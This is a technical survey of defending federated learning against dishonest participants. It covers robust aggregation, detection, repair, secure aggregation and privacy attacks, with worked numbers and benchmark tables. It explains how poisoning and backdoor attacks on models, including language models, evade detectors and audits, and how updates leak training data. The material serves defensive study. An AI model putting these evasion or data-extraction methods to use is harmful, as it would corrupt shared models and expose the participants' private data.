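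Karimireddy and colleagues proved this formally. In the worst case, the squared error in the direction of training is at least proportional to δ × ζ², where δ is the dishonest share and ζ² is the spread caused by uneven data. More rounds of training don't lower this minimum.

Uneven data also lower the dishonest share that any rule can tolerate. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, let the honest participants' differences grow with the size of their average gradient g, which is the direction and steepness of the change that training calls for:

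spread of the honest gradients ≤ G² + B² × ‖g‖²

G² allows for differences that remain at the end of training, and B determines how fast they may grow as g increases. Under this assumption, no rule can guarantee anything once the dishonest share reaches 1/(2 + B²). This limit is a half for B = 0, a third for B = 1 and a sixth for B = 2. These limits are for the worst-case data that fit the assumption, so a particular group of hospitals may be easier to protect.

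If the model is large enough to fit every honest participant's data at once, honest updates all approach zero by the end of training, and a false one stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the correct model, and they expect most realistic models to be large enough. However, the proof requires B², which measures how uneven the data is, to be below 1/(60 × c × δ), where c depends on the rule and δ is the dishonest share of participants. With c = 1 and δ = 10%, B² has to be below one sixth, so the data can be only mildly uneven.

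### Averaging neighbouring updates first

Some of the harm to honest minorities is avoidable. Suppose ten honest hospitals send updates, six of +1 and four of −1. The average is 0.2, but the median is 1, the same as if all ten had sent +1.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues add a step called nearest-neighbour mixing before the aggregation rule. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. With f = 1, each average covers nine updates. Each +1 becomes the average of six +1s and three −1s, or 0.33. Each −1 becomes the average of four −1s and five +1s, or 0.11. The median falls from 1 to 0.33, much closer to the correct 0.2.

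Mixing helps because it makes the honest updates more alike, so the middle one represents the group better. An extreme false update is the furthest from all the honest ones, so it stays out of their averages. The update from the lone hospital with rare cases is also left out, because the nine +1s are one another's nearest neighbours, and the median is still 1. A server that allows for one dishonest participant in ten can't also protect a single honest outlier.

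An older method, bucketing, shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the rule to the group averages. With groups of two, the median in the example is 0 for about 95% of shuffles and 1 for the rest. In the test on unbalanced digits without an attacker, bucketing in pairs raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6%. But one false update corrupts its group's average, so pairing can double the share of dishonest inputs to the rule.

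Allouah, Gupta and colleagues compared the two methods on very uneven digit data, with 4 of the 17 participants dishonest and five kinds of attack. The table gives the accuracy of each combination under the attack that lowered it most. Accuracy without an attack was 98%.

| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
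| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |

Every rule had its best worst-case accuracy with mixing, although the geometric median did better without it against one attack (92% instead of 81%). Like the scores of Shejwalkar and colleagues, these are the highest accuracy at any training step, here out of 800, so they could hide a late collapse.

In one of the five attacks, the dishonest participants all send copies of one honest participant's update instead of fabricated values, which gives that participant's data too much weight. When 5 of 25 participants did this in tests by Karimireddy and colleagues with uneven data, accuracy was 93% with plain averaging, which offers no defence, but 64% and 37% with two robust rules, the median and Krum.

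### Small deviations that add up

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that small, carefully chosen changes to the updates from 20% of participants could reduce an image model's accuracy by 50% while evading detection by all existing defences.

This attack works because honest updates are noisy. Suppose that honest updates to some parameter average +0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, and that a fifth of the participants are dishonest and always send −0.4. This is only half a standard deviation from the honest average, so it looks normal in any single round. But the plain average of all updates is now 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0, and the parameter stops improving. If there are many participants and the noise follows a bell curve, the median is even worse, at about −0.22, and moves the parameter the wrong way in every round.

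Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any aggregation rule that uses only the current round's updates can leave an error that remains however long training lasts. In the worst case, this error is proportional to the share of dishonest participants multiplied by the variance of the noise.

Their remedy is to average each participant's updates over many rounds. The noise in an honest participant's updates largely cancels out over time, while a deliberate bias doesn't. After averaging over 100 rounds, the honest values have a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the dishonest value of −0.4 is now five standard deviations from their mean. The median of these long-term averages is about 0.07, close to the correct 0.1.

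In practice, each participant sends a running average of its updates, called momentum, which might be 0.99 times the old average plus 0.01 times the new update. The server then combines these averages using the median or another robust rule. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) calls this the leading approach.

Momentum requires the same participants to return round after round. That suits a consortium of hospitals, but phones take part too rarely. Participants can also switch between honest and dishonest behaviour, and a dishonest participant's old updates continue to affect its running average after it turns honest. If a different group is dishonest in each round, the theorem applies to every rule, with or without memory.

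Switching is also a problem for rules that assume a fixed share of participants is dishonest. Zhang, Yang and colleagues note that these rules discard honest updates in rounds without an attack and let false ones through when many participants attack at once.

### The 2025 benchmark

Researchers usually test a new rule against a few attacks of their own choosing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead tested 17 defences against 15 attacks, on handwritten digits and small photographs. They used even and uneven data and two training procedures, which made 2,040 combinations. Eight of the attacks try to ruin the model, and seven aim at particular wrong answers, mostly through backdoors. The table shows averages over all the attacks of each type:

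| Rule | Accuracy under disruptive attacks: digits | Photographs | Success of targeted attacks: digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Geometric median | 59.5% | 66.8% | 62.5% | 51.7% |
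| Clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | 74.1% | 59.8% |
| FLTrust (uses trusted data) | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on digits and 71.2% on photographs. FLTrust therefore prevented nearly all the disruption, but it uses outside information that the other rules don't have.

None of the basic rules did well in every column. Clipping protected accuracy on digits better than the median did, but it did little to stop targeted attacks. Krum and Multi-Krum stopped most targeted attacks, but were worse than the plain average against disruption on digits. An operator worried about both disruptive and targeted attacks would have to combine methods. FLAME, which groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise, kept accuracy at 76.6% and 67.4% under disruptive attacks and held the success rate of targeted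 attacks to 22.2% and 17.9%.

Krum would probably do better in most real systems than it did in the digit tests. Those tests apparently had 24 dishonest participants out of 50, and Krum's guarantee covers at most 23. Bucketing came last under disruptive attacks, with 38.5% and 41.1%, although it had done well in its inventors' tests. The benchmark combined bucketing with Krum, and even groups of two would have put the combination beyond its guaranteed limit on both datasets. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues raised the dishonest share on digits from 10% to 48%, Krum's accuracy fell by about 35%, while FLTrust's fell by about 1%.

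Uneven data made every defence worse against disruptive attacks. FLTrust still averaged about 80%, but the next best defences, including clipping, averaged only about 66%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that there are almost no robust defences for uneven data. Nearest-neighbour mixing, which addresses this problem directly, was not among the 17 defences.

### Language models and the cost of computing

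The benchmark used small image models. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same defences on language models with 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters, which participants fine-tuned to sort texts by topic. The attackers kept their updates close to the shared model to avoid detection.

| Defence | News, smaller model | News, larger model | Questions, smaller model | Questions, larger model |
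|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 85.7% | 89.2% | 54.1% | 62.5% |
| FoolsGold | 88.0% | 89.6% | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| FLTrust | 87.5% | 90.2% | 56.5% | 64.6% |
| New method | 89.0% | 91.4% | 61.1% | 66.5% |

The new method links each update to the ones most similar to it and trains a small neural network to reproduce these links. Updates get less weight if the network reproduces their links badly or if they don't fit the participant's history. The method had the highest accuracy in all four tests, but only by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. FLTrust, which was clearly the best on images, came behind FoolsGold in three of the four. The comparison ranks the defences but doesn't show how much damage any of them prevented, because it includes neither plain averaging nor a run without an attack. Classifying texts is also a much narrower task than answering questions freely, where a backdoor can more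 easily go unnoticed.

Robust rules take more computation than averaging. For n participants and d parameters, the work grows with n × d for the median and clipping, and with n² × d for Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing, which compare every pair of updates. In the benchmark, most of the statistical rules took 15 to 53 times as long as the plain average on a small digit-recognition model. This is often acceptable, because averaging is a small part of the total work in training. With 24 participants, Krum compares only 276 pairs, but in a large round of phones both Krum and FoolsGold would need millions of comparisons.

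Storage is also a problem with very large models. An update for 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so the 24 or so updates in a typical round of Covenant-72B would fill about 3.5 terabytes without compression. Clipping needs the least storage, because the server can shorten each update as it arrives, add it to a running total and delete it. To compute a median, the server needs every participant's value for a parameter at the same time, although it can work through the model in blocks.

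More parameters can also make a rule less accurate. If an attacker shifts each of a million parameters by 0.001, too little to notice in any one of them, the whole update moves by 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) explains that, for this reason, the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean can grow with the square root of the number of parameters. Some rules avoid this growth, but Karimireddy and colleagues note that their computing time increases with the square of the number of parameters, which makes them far too slow for a model with a billion parameters.

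Fine-tuning makes the updates much smaller. In low-rank adaptation, the usual method, participants leave the model's large tables of parameters unchanged. For each large table, they train two narrow ones, A and B, whose product is added to it. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, while two narrow tables of width 8 have 65,536 in total, 256 times fewer.

But comparing the narrow tables directly can be misleading. In the simplest case, A and B are single numbers. One participant sends A = 1 and B = 1, and another sends A = −1 and B = −1. Both products are 1, so the participants want the same change, but their updates look like opposites. If the server averages A and B separately, both become 0 and the change disappears. Li, Cai and colleagues avoid the misleading comparison by multiplying the tables first, which brings back some of the computation that the narrow tables save.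 They still average A and B separately. Participants start each round from the same tables, so such extreme cases should be rare.

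## Detecting dishonest participants and undoing their work

Robust aggregation rules limit the damage from false updates, but the server has to identify dishonest participants before it can exclude or penalise them. To do this, it needs something to compare their updates with, such as a dataset it trusts or each participant's past behaviour.

### Comparing updates with the server's own

FLTrust resisted disruptive attacks best in the 2025 benchmark, and Mouri and colleagues recommend it. It relies on a few examples that the operator has collected and checked. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) used only 100 examples in most of their tests. They mention that Google had its employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset.

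In each round, the server does the following:

1. It trains a copy of the shared model on its own examples, which gives it an update of its own.
2. It measures the angle between each participant's update and its own. The cosine of this angle is the participant's trust score, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The server raises negative scores to 0.
3. It stretches or shrinks every update to the length of its own.
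4. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights.

Suppose that a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (2, 0):

| Participant | Update sent | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (3, 4) | 0.6 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Honest B | (4, −3) | 0.8 | (1.6, −1.2) |
| Attacker | (−50, 0) | 0 | (−2, 0) |

The result is (0.6 × (1.2, 1.6) + 0.8 × (1.6, −1.2)) / 1.4 = (1.43, 0), and the attacker has no influence on it. Scaling up an update wouldn't help the attacker either, because (30, 40) would count the same as A's (3, 4).

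FLTrust uses the server's own update to set the direction but leaves it out of the average. When Cao, Fang and colleagues added it to the average in a test on handwritten digits, an attack designed against FLTrust raised the error rate to 94%, compared with 6% for the normal version. The server still needed the participants' updates, since training on its 100 examples alone gave an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust without an attack.

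In tests on six datasets with 20% dishonest participants, FLTrust's error rate under disruptive attacks was at most 4 percentage points higher than that of plain averaging with no attack. Backdoors worked at most 3% of the time. FLTrust withstood the attack designed for it with 40% to 60% of participants dishonest, depending on the dataset. It can tolerate more than the usual limit of one half dishonest participants because the trusted examples provide outside information.

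Those examples have to resemble the participants' data. In a test with ten categories of photographs, the researchers took more and more of the trusted examples from a single category:

| Trusted examples from one category | Error rate without an attack | Error rate under the attack designed for FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

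An error rate of 90% is no better than guessing. A hundred photographs are easy to balance, but an operator who can't see the participants' data may not know what a balanced sample looks like.

A trust score of 0 is also poor evidence of dishonesty. The hospital with rare cases, described earlier, would score 0 if the server's examples came from ordinary patients.

### Testing the model with and without an update

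The operator can also keep the trusted examples out of training and use them as a test. The server combines the round's updates twice, once with a given participant's update and once without it, and measures the loss of each resulting model on the test examples. If the update raises the loss, the server rejects it. Khan and colleagues call this loss-based rejection. A variant compares the number of wrong answers instead of the loss. Some open training runs use similar tests to decide how much to pay participants.

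Suppose that, in the earlier example of nine updates of +1 and one of −20, the parameter starts at 0, its best value is 1, and the loss is the squared distance from that value. With all ten updates, the parameter moves to −1.1 and the loss is 4.41. Removing the −20 lowers the loss to 0, while removing any one of the +1s raises it to 5.44.

A backdoor passes this test because it hardly affects the loss on ordinary examples. In a large round, one update among thousands also changes the loss too little to measure, and the server would have to test each participant separately. Cao, Fang and colleagues note that an earlier study found this kind of rejection ineffective in many cases.

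If the server has no suitable examples, it can ask participants to test the model on their own. *Optimized Client-side Detection of Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated learning* explains that this suits unevenly distributed data, but only works if participants report their results truthfully. A dishonest participant could report that a good model is bad.

*SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests groups of three participants instead of individuals, so the server sees only each group's combined update. If a group's update makes the model worse, all three members get a bad mark. The groups change from round to round, and a participant with too many bad marks has to leave.

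Suppose that 10 of 100 participants are dishonest and that one false update always spoils its group's result. A dishonest participant gets a bad mark in every round. An honest one gets a bad mark only when it shares a group with a dishonest one, which happens in about 19% of rounds. After 20 rounds, dishonest participants have 20 bad marks each and honest ones have about 4 on average, so a limit of 12 would separate them well. But Zhao and colleagues assume that dishonest participants cheat in every round. If they cheated in only a fifth of rounds, they would collect about five bad marks each and avoid removal.

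### Predicting the next update

The method in *FLDetector* (2022) needs no trusted data. An honest participant trains on much the same data in every round, so its updates should change in a predictable way as the shared model changes. As Khan and colleagues describe it, the server predicts each participant's next update from the last one:

predicted update = last update + H × (change in the shared model since then)

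H describes how updates change when the model moves, and the server estimates it from recent rounds. Suppose a participant last sent +0.50, the parameter has since risen by 0.2, and H is −0.5. The server predicts that the next update will be 0.50 + (−0.5 × 0.2) = 0.40. If the participant sends 0.42, the prediction is off by 0.02, but if it sends −3, the error is 3.40.

The server combines these errors over several rounds into a suspicion score and checks whether the participants' scores fall into separate groups. If they do, it treats the group with the higher scores as malicious, removes its members and restarts the training.

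This requires individual updates from the same participants over many rounds, so it suits hospitals better than phones. It also measures consistency rather than honesty, so a participant who trains correctly on the same false data in every round should be about as predictable as an honest one.

### When most of the accused are honest

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 participants are dishonest, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. These rates are close to what Zhao and colleagues report for SMTFL. The detector would flag 95 dishonest participants and 495 honest ones, or about five honest participants for every dishonest one.

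The ratio depends heavily on how many participants are dishonest in the first place:

| Dishonest share | Honest participants flagged per dishonest one | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 83% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 68% |
| 1% | 5.2 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 526 | 0.2% |

This detector looks dependable when 20% of participants are dishonest, as in many experiments. If only 0.01% are dishonest, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones with manipulated software, almost everyone it flags is honest. If 1% are dishonest, the detector must flag no more than about one in 10,000 honest participants for 99% of its accusations to be correct.

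Waiting for repeated flags before accusing a participant helps if the detection errors are independent between rounds. If 1% of participants are dishonest, requiring flags in two separate rounds raises the share of correct accusations from 16% to 78%, and requiring three raises it to 99%.

Uneven data undermine this remedy. A detector compares each update with the server's direction, with other updates or with a prediction, and uneven data make honest updates differ more from all of these. The operator can allow larger differences, which makes attackers harder to detect, or accept more false positives. The false positives also tend to fall on the same participants every time. If the 5% whom the detector wrongly flags are always the hospitals with unusual patients, they will be flagged three times in a row as reliably as an attacker, and the detector will still flag about five honest participants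 for every attacker.

That matters most when flags lead to penalties. If every flag led to a fine, an honest participant would pay one on average every 20 rounds, and might well leave. False positives also weaken the deterrent, because honest behaviour no longer protects anyone from the fine. If c is the chance that the detector flags a cheat and f the chance that it flags an honest participant, cheating raises the expected fine by only:

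(c − f) × fine

If a detector flags 95% of cheaters and 5% of honest participants, a $100 fine for being flagged discourages cheating as much as a $90 fine that every cheater and no honest participant pays. A flag is therefore more useful for deciding whose work to check more closely than for justifying a penalty.

### What fifty defence papers tested

Detection rates also depend on how researchers test defences. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and identified six common flaws. They then retested three defences: the trimmed mean, FLDetector, and FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model. The table shows some of their results, mostly with 20% dishonest participants.

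| Flaw | Share of papers | Result of a retest |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits | About 30% | Under attack, the trimmed mean lost at most 2 points of accuracy on MNIST, but up to 50% on photographs |
| Evenly spread data | About 50% | On pictures of clothing, the trimmed mean's accuracy under attack was 80% with mildly uneven data and 59% with very uneven data |
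| Slow training, with a message after every step | About 40% | An attack cut accuracy on digits from 96% to 81% with slow training, and from 98% to 96% with federated averaging |
| No test of cross-device training | 76% | With about 300,000 participants, a dishonest share below 2% had no effect on plain averaging |
| Simplistic attacks, such as random noise or swapped labels | About 40% | An attack designed against FLDetector often escaped detection |
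| No results for individual participants | 96% | Some participants' accuracy was far below the average, with or without an attack |

Easy data and simplistic attacks make a defence look stronger in tests than it is, while slow training and small groups exaggerate the damage attackers can do. An operator could therefore spend too much on an unnecessary defence or trust one that doesn't work.

FLDetector did especially badly. It missed every dishonest participant on FEMNIST, a dataset of many people's handwriting, although it made no mistakes on digits or clothing when Khan and colleagues slightly altered the data. Handwriting differs from person to person, so the false updates blended in with the honest ones.

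Khan and colleagues then had the dishonest participants calculate the server's prediction themselves and send updates that differed from it by about as much as honest updates normally do. When 20% of participants were dishonest and training on the clothing pictures was slow, FLDetector flagged 70% of the dishonest participants and 62% of the honest ones. By the formula above, a $100 fine based on these flags would discourage cheating only as much as an $8 fine imposed without errors.

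### Tracing a behaviour to its source

Sometimes people discover the damage only after the model's release, for example when a user finds a phrase that triggers a backdoor. If the server has kept every version of the shared model, it can test the phrase on old versions to find the round in which the backdoor first appeared. A binary search takes about 12 tests for a run of 3,000 rounds, provided that the backdoor stayed active after it appeared. The server can then rebuild that round's model several times, leaving out a different participant's update each time. If the backdoor disappears only when one particular update is left out, that update is the likely source.

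With secure aggregation, the server has no access to individual updates, so it can trace a backdoor to a round but not to a participant. Leaving out one update at a time can also fail when several participants collude, because the others' updates may keep the backdoor in place. Even identifying a participant doesn't establish intent, because they may have unknowingly trained on poisoned text.

Tracing and most methods of repair require the server to store old updates, which can reveal private data. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *FedRecover* that storing them creates an additional risk if someone breaks into the server after training. SMTFL encrypts the stored updates and splits the key among the participants, so that no one, including the operator, can read an update unless a majority of participants agree.

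### Repairing the model

By the time a detector has seen enough rounds to identify a culprit, that participant's updates may have changed the shared model considerably.

The quickest repair is to roll the model back to a version from before the attack and continue training without the culprits. But Cao, Jia and colleagues point out that the start of the attack is unknown. The safe alternative is to retrain from the beginning with the remaining participants. For a run like Google's Japanese keyboard model, that would take another 3,000 rounds over 38 days.

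When Cao, Jia and colleagues simply replayed the honest updates the server had stored, the resulting models were nearly as bad as random guessing. Those updates were corrections to the poisoned model, and they don't fit the new one.

FedRecover therefore adjusts them. For each remaining participant and round, the server estimates what the participant would have sent:

estimated update = stored update + H × (repaired model − original model)

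Here H is an estimate of how that participant's updates change as the model changes. Errors in the estimated updates can build up, so the server requests real updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. It also requests one from any participant whose estimated update is unusually large. In a run of 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule requires real updates in 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 rounds, about 89% fewer than requesting them in every round.

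In one test on images of digits, 40 of 100 participants had planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover reduced its success rate to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on normal images. Full retraining gave the same results, but FedRecover took 88% less work from the participants.

Khan and colleagues confirmed that FedRecover works well on easy data. After an attack cut accuracy on digits from 92% to 80%, FedRecover restored it to 91%. But the repaired models remained 11 percentage points below their original accuracy on FEMNIST and 19 points below on photographs.

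The two groups also disagree about how much detection errors matter. Cao, Jia and colleagues found that FedRecover nearly always matched full retraining, even when the detector missed some attackers and wrongly excluded some honest participants. In a test by Khan and colleagues with both error rates at 30%, accuracy reached only 67%, compared with 82% without an attack. The results are compatible because full retraining also loses accuracy if some attackers remain. The 67% figure is more relevant to an operator who wants to restore the original accuracy.

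A more serious objection is that FedRecover may not save anything when training is fast. Khan and colleagues compared it with ordinary retraining that used the same number of real updates. In one test, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, while 40 rounds of retraining from scratch reached about 80%. FedRecover also needed about 200 gigabytes of storage for a small digit-recognition model. Storing the updates from 1,000 rounds for a model the size of Covenant-72B would take about 3.5 petabytes without compression.

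*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Crab, a method that reduces both the storage and the work needed for recovery. The server keeps records only from rounds in which the model changed a lot, and only for the participants who contributed most to the change. Once the culprits are identified, the server estimates how much they influenced each stored version of the model and returns to the latest one in which their influence was small, so the repair doesn't have to start from the beginning. Jiang and colleagues report that Crab was faster than earlier methods and used less memory, with only a slight loss of accuracy.

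An operator without stored updates can still train the poisoned model further on clean examples. In the digit tests by Cao, Jia and colleagues, this took about 1,000 examples to match FedRecover, and it worked much worse when the examples differed from the participants' data. The experiment by Ersoy and colleagues showed that it also doesn't reliably remove a hidden trigger from a language model.

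## Checking updates that must stay private

Most of the rules and detectors described so far need access to individual updates. Many systems hide these updates from the server because an update can reveal the data used to compute it.

### How an update gives away data

Take a simple model that predicts a patient's risk from age and blood pressure:

prediction = w₁ × age + w₂ × pressure + b

In a training step on one patient, w₁ changes in proportion to the model's error times the patient's age, w₂ in proportion to the error times the blood pressure, and b in proportion to the error alone. If an update changes w₁ by −1.86, w₂ by −4.50 and b by −0.03, anyone who sees it can divide the first two numbers by the third and learn that the patient is 62 and has a blood pressure of 150. That includes the server and anyone who intercepts an unencrypted update.

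Training on several patients at once mixes their data. If the same step also covers a patient aged 40 with a blood pressure of 120, the division might give 73 and 165, which match neither patient. But a large network has many neurons, and each reacts to different examples. If a neuron reacts to only one example, an attacker can recover that example, subtract its effect from the rest of the update and look for the next one.

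*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) developed this idea using the theory of error-correcting codes. The attacker only observed an honestly trained network, yet recovered 94% to 100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128. Earlier attacks that used a single round recovered about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the network's parameters.

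In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) are much less worried. They tested standard image networks at modern resolutions and found that up-to-date designs consistently resisted meaningful reconstruction of training images by a server that follows the protocol. They argue that many published successes depend on simplified networks or unrealistic training settings. The two findings may be compatible, because the attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi requires participants to send the result of a single training step, whereas participants in federated averaging take many steps before sending an update. An operator can't safely assume either outcome without testing its own model.

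A dishonest server can also alter the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more about participants' data. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Guler (2026) used this attack to reconstruct text and images from low-rank adaptation updates, so sending only a small set of additional parameters doesn't keep the data secret. *TIGER* (2026) points out that participants may notice such an attack if they can inspect the model they receive.

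### Recovering other members' sentences

Hiding individual updates from the server doesn't protect participants from one another, because each receives the combined result. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, November 2026) showed that an ordinary participant can recover other participants' sentences word for word from that result.

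The attacker follows the protocol and compares the shared model before and after a round. The difference gives the average of everyone's updates, from which the attacker subtracts its own. What remains is a mixture of the other participants' updates, and the attacker takes it apart in a loop:

1. In many language models, the parameters that represent a word change only if the word occurs in the training text, so the attacker can list the words used.
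2. The attacker assembles these words into likely sentences, guided by the language model itself and by traces in the update of which word followed which.
3. For each candidate, the attacker calculates the update that the sentence would have caused and checks whether the mixture contains it.
4. The attacker subtracts the confirmed sentences from the mixture, which makes the remaining ones easier to find, and starts again.

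In one test with film reviews, the mixture contained 128 sentences from four participants. The first pass recovered 51 of them, and seven more passes recovered another 49, with no false ones. Earlier methods recovered no complete sentence in any of the settings tested.

The attack works best on one family of language models, and it recovers a smaller share of sentences as the mixture grows. It recovered a little over 40% from a mixture of 512 short sentences and close to none from much larger mixtures. On longer emails, up to a third of the sentences it reported were wrong. Recovery depends on the number of tokens in the mixture relative to the model's width, which is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. Beyond the limit of earlier methods, the attack did best on mixtures with up to four times as many tokens as the width, where it recovered up to 80.2% of sentences.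 If ten hospitals each trained a model with a width of 4,096 on 1,000 notes of 50 tokens in a round, the mixture would contain about 122 times as many tokens as the width. The immediate danger is therefore to small groups that train on little text per round.

Shrikanth and colleagues found that capping the size of the updates made no difference to the attack, but adding random noise stopped it completely at every level they tried.

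### Questioning participants about their copy of the model

Some participants manipulate the training to extract more information about others' data. For example, a participant can train the model to do worse on a particular record. If another participant has that record, their honest training will soon repair the damage, which reveals that the record was in their data. A participant can also use the shared model to guide a second program that generates imitations of the others' data. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (2026) describes another attack, which alters selected parameters of a language model.

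In *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning*, Kuehne-Schlinkert (2026) proposes a test for consortia that trust their server. Each round, the server sends all participants 16 new examples that nobody could have predicted. Each participant calculates how its copy of the model would change if it trained on them, and returns a short fingerprint of the result. The server does the same calculation. If a participant has altered its copy, the fingerprints don't match.

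Honest participants' computers round numbers slightly differently, so the test has to tolerate small differences. At most 3.2% of the fingerprint differed between these computers, while the attacks changed at least 65% of it. The test allows 5%. On a public set of photographs, the test caught the attacker in all 48 cases and made no false accusations. It also worked when 40% of 50 participants were dishonest, because the server compares each answer with its own, not with the other participants'.

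However, the attacker can keep an untouched copy of the model and use it to answer the server's questions. When Kuehne-Schlinkert tested this, the server caught none of the 48 attackers. Timing each participant's answers didn't help. It either missed participants who were secretly analysing the model or accused honest ones when network delays varied a lot. The test also can't detect the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, because that attacker doesn't alter anything.

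The fingerprint test takes only 32 milliseconds of server time per round and stops people who use ready-made attack software. It is a weak deterrent because storing a second copy of a model takes almost no resources. A mismatch also doesn't establish a motive, and the system classified 15 of 16 detected spies as saboteurs.

### Masks that cancel out

Secure aggregation protects updates from the server. The common version uses random numbers, called masks, that disappear when the server adds everything up. Three hospitals, A, B and C, have updates of 5, 2 and −1. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one of the two adds to its update and the other subtracts:

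| Hospital | Update | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40 | −17 | | 28 |
| B | 2 | −40 | | +23 | −15 |
| C | −1 | | +17 | −23 | −7 |
| **Sum** | **6** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **6** |

The server receives 28, −15 and −7, and learns only that the updates add up to 6. Real protocols draw the masks from a huge range and let the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so each number sent is equally likely to be any value in that range.

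If C loses its connection before sending its number, the sum is 13 instead of 7, because the masks A and B shared with C no longer cancel. A and B can then reveal those masks so that the server can correct the sum. But if C's message was only late, the server can now remove the masks from it and read C's update. Practical protocols therefore have each participant add another mask of its own. The others help the server remove either that mask or the shared ones, but never both.

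In the original protocol, every pair of participants has to agree on a mask, which takes about 21 million agreements for 6,500 phones. Sabater, Bellet and Ramon (2020), in *An Accurate, Scalable and Verifiable Protocol for Federated Differentially Private Averaging*, proved that each participant only needs to agree on masks with a much smaller number of randomly chosen partners.

Masks protect an update only if enough of the other participants are honest. In a round of three, if two participants tell the server their updates, it can work out the third. A dishonest operator could do the same by filling a round with fake participants that it controls. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) names such Sybil attacks as a weakness of cryptographic aggregation.

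The secrecy also protects participants who cheat. If C sends an update of −1,000, the sum becomes −993, which reveals that something is wrong but doesn't show who is responsible, because all three numbers the server received look random. For the same reason, the server can't take a median of the updates, compare their directions or keep a record of anyone's behaviour. A participant can also cheat by changing a mask. If B subtracts 50 instead of the agreed 40, the sum falls by 10, just as if B had lowered its update by 10.

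### Proving that a hidden update is small

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A participant can use one to prove that its hidden update is within a size limit.

The participant first sends the server a commitment to its number, which works like a sealed envelope. The server can't read the number, and the participant can't change it afterwards. To prove that the number lies between 0 and 15, the participant also commits to its four binary digits, which for 13 are 1, 1, 0 and 1. It then proves that each digit is either 0 or 1 and that together they make up the committed number. Four binary digits can't represent 1,000, so a participant with that number can't produce a valid proof.

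An update has many parameters, and the limit usually applies to its overall length. With a limit of 5, the update (3, 4) is just acceptable because 3² + 4² = 25 = 5². The participant proves that the hidden numbers meet the limit and that its masked update contains those same numbers. The server can add up commitments without opening them, which makes them suitable for secure aggregation.

In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) built such a system for a single server. In *Armadillo*, Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) compare it with their own system and two others, EIFFeL and ACORN. In the table, n is the number of participants in the round, d is the number of parameters, and k is the number of participants who help decrypt the sum.

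| System | What it can check | Each participant's work grows with | Exchanges with the server | Finishes if someone cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | Any rule | d × n² | 4 | Yes |
| RoFL | Size | d × log n | 6 | No |
| ACORN, detecting version | Size | d × log n | 7 | No |
| ACORN, robust version | Size | d × log n + log² n | 6 + log n | Yes |
| Armadillo | Size | d + k (n + k for helpers) | 3 | Yes |

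EIFFeL is the most flexible, but each participant has to do a hundred times as much work when there are ten times as many participants. RoFL and the first version of ACORN have to abandon the round when they discover cheating, so a saboteur can stop the training by sending invalid messages. The robust version of ACORN avoids this but needs 9 to 13 exchanges when there are 1,000 participants. Each exchange requires waiting for slow phones, which can take longer than the calculations. Armadillo needs three exchanges. Ma and colleagues report that it calculated a sum up to 8.9 times as fast as the robust ACORN, although each participant does about 1.6 times as much computation.

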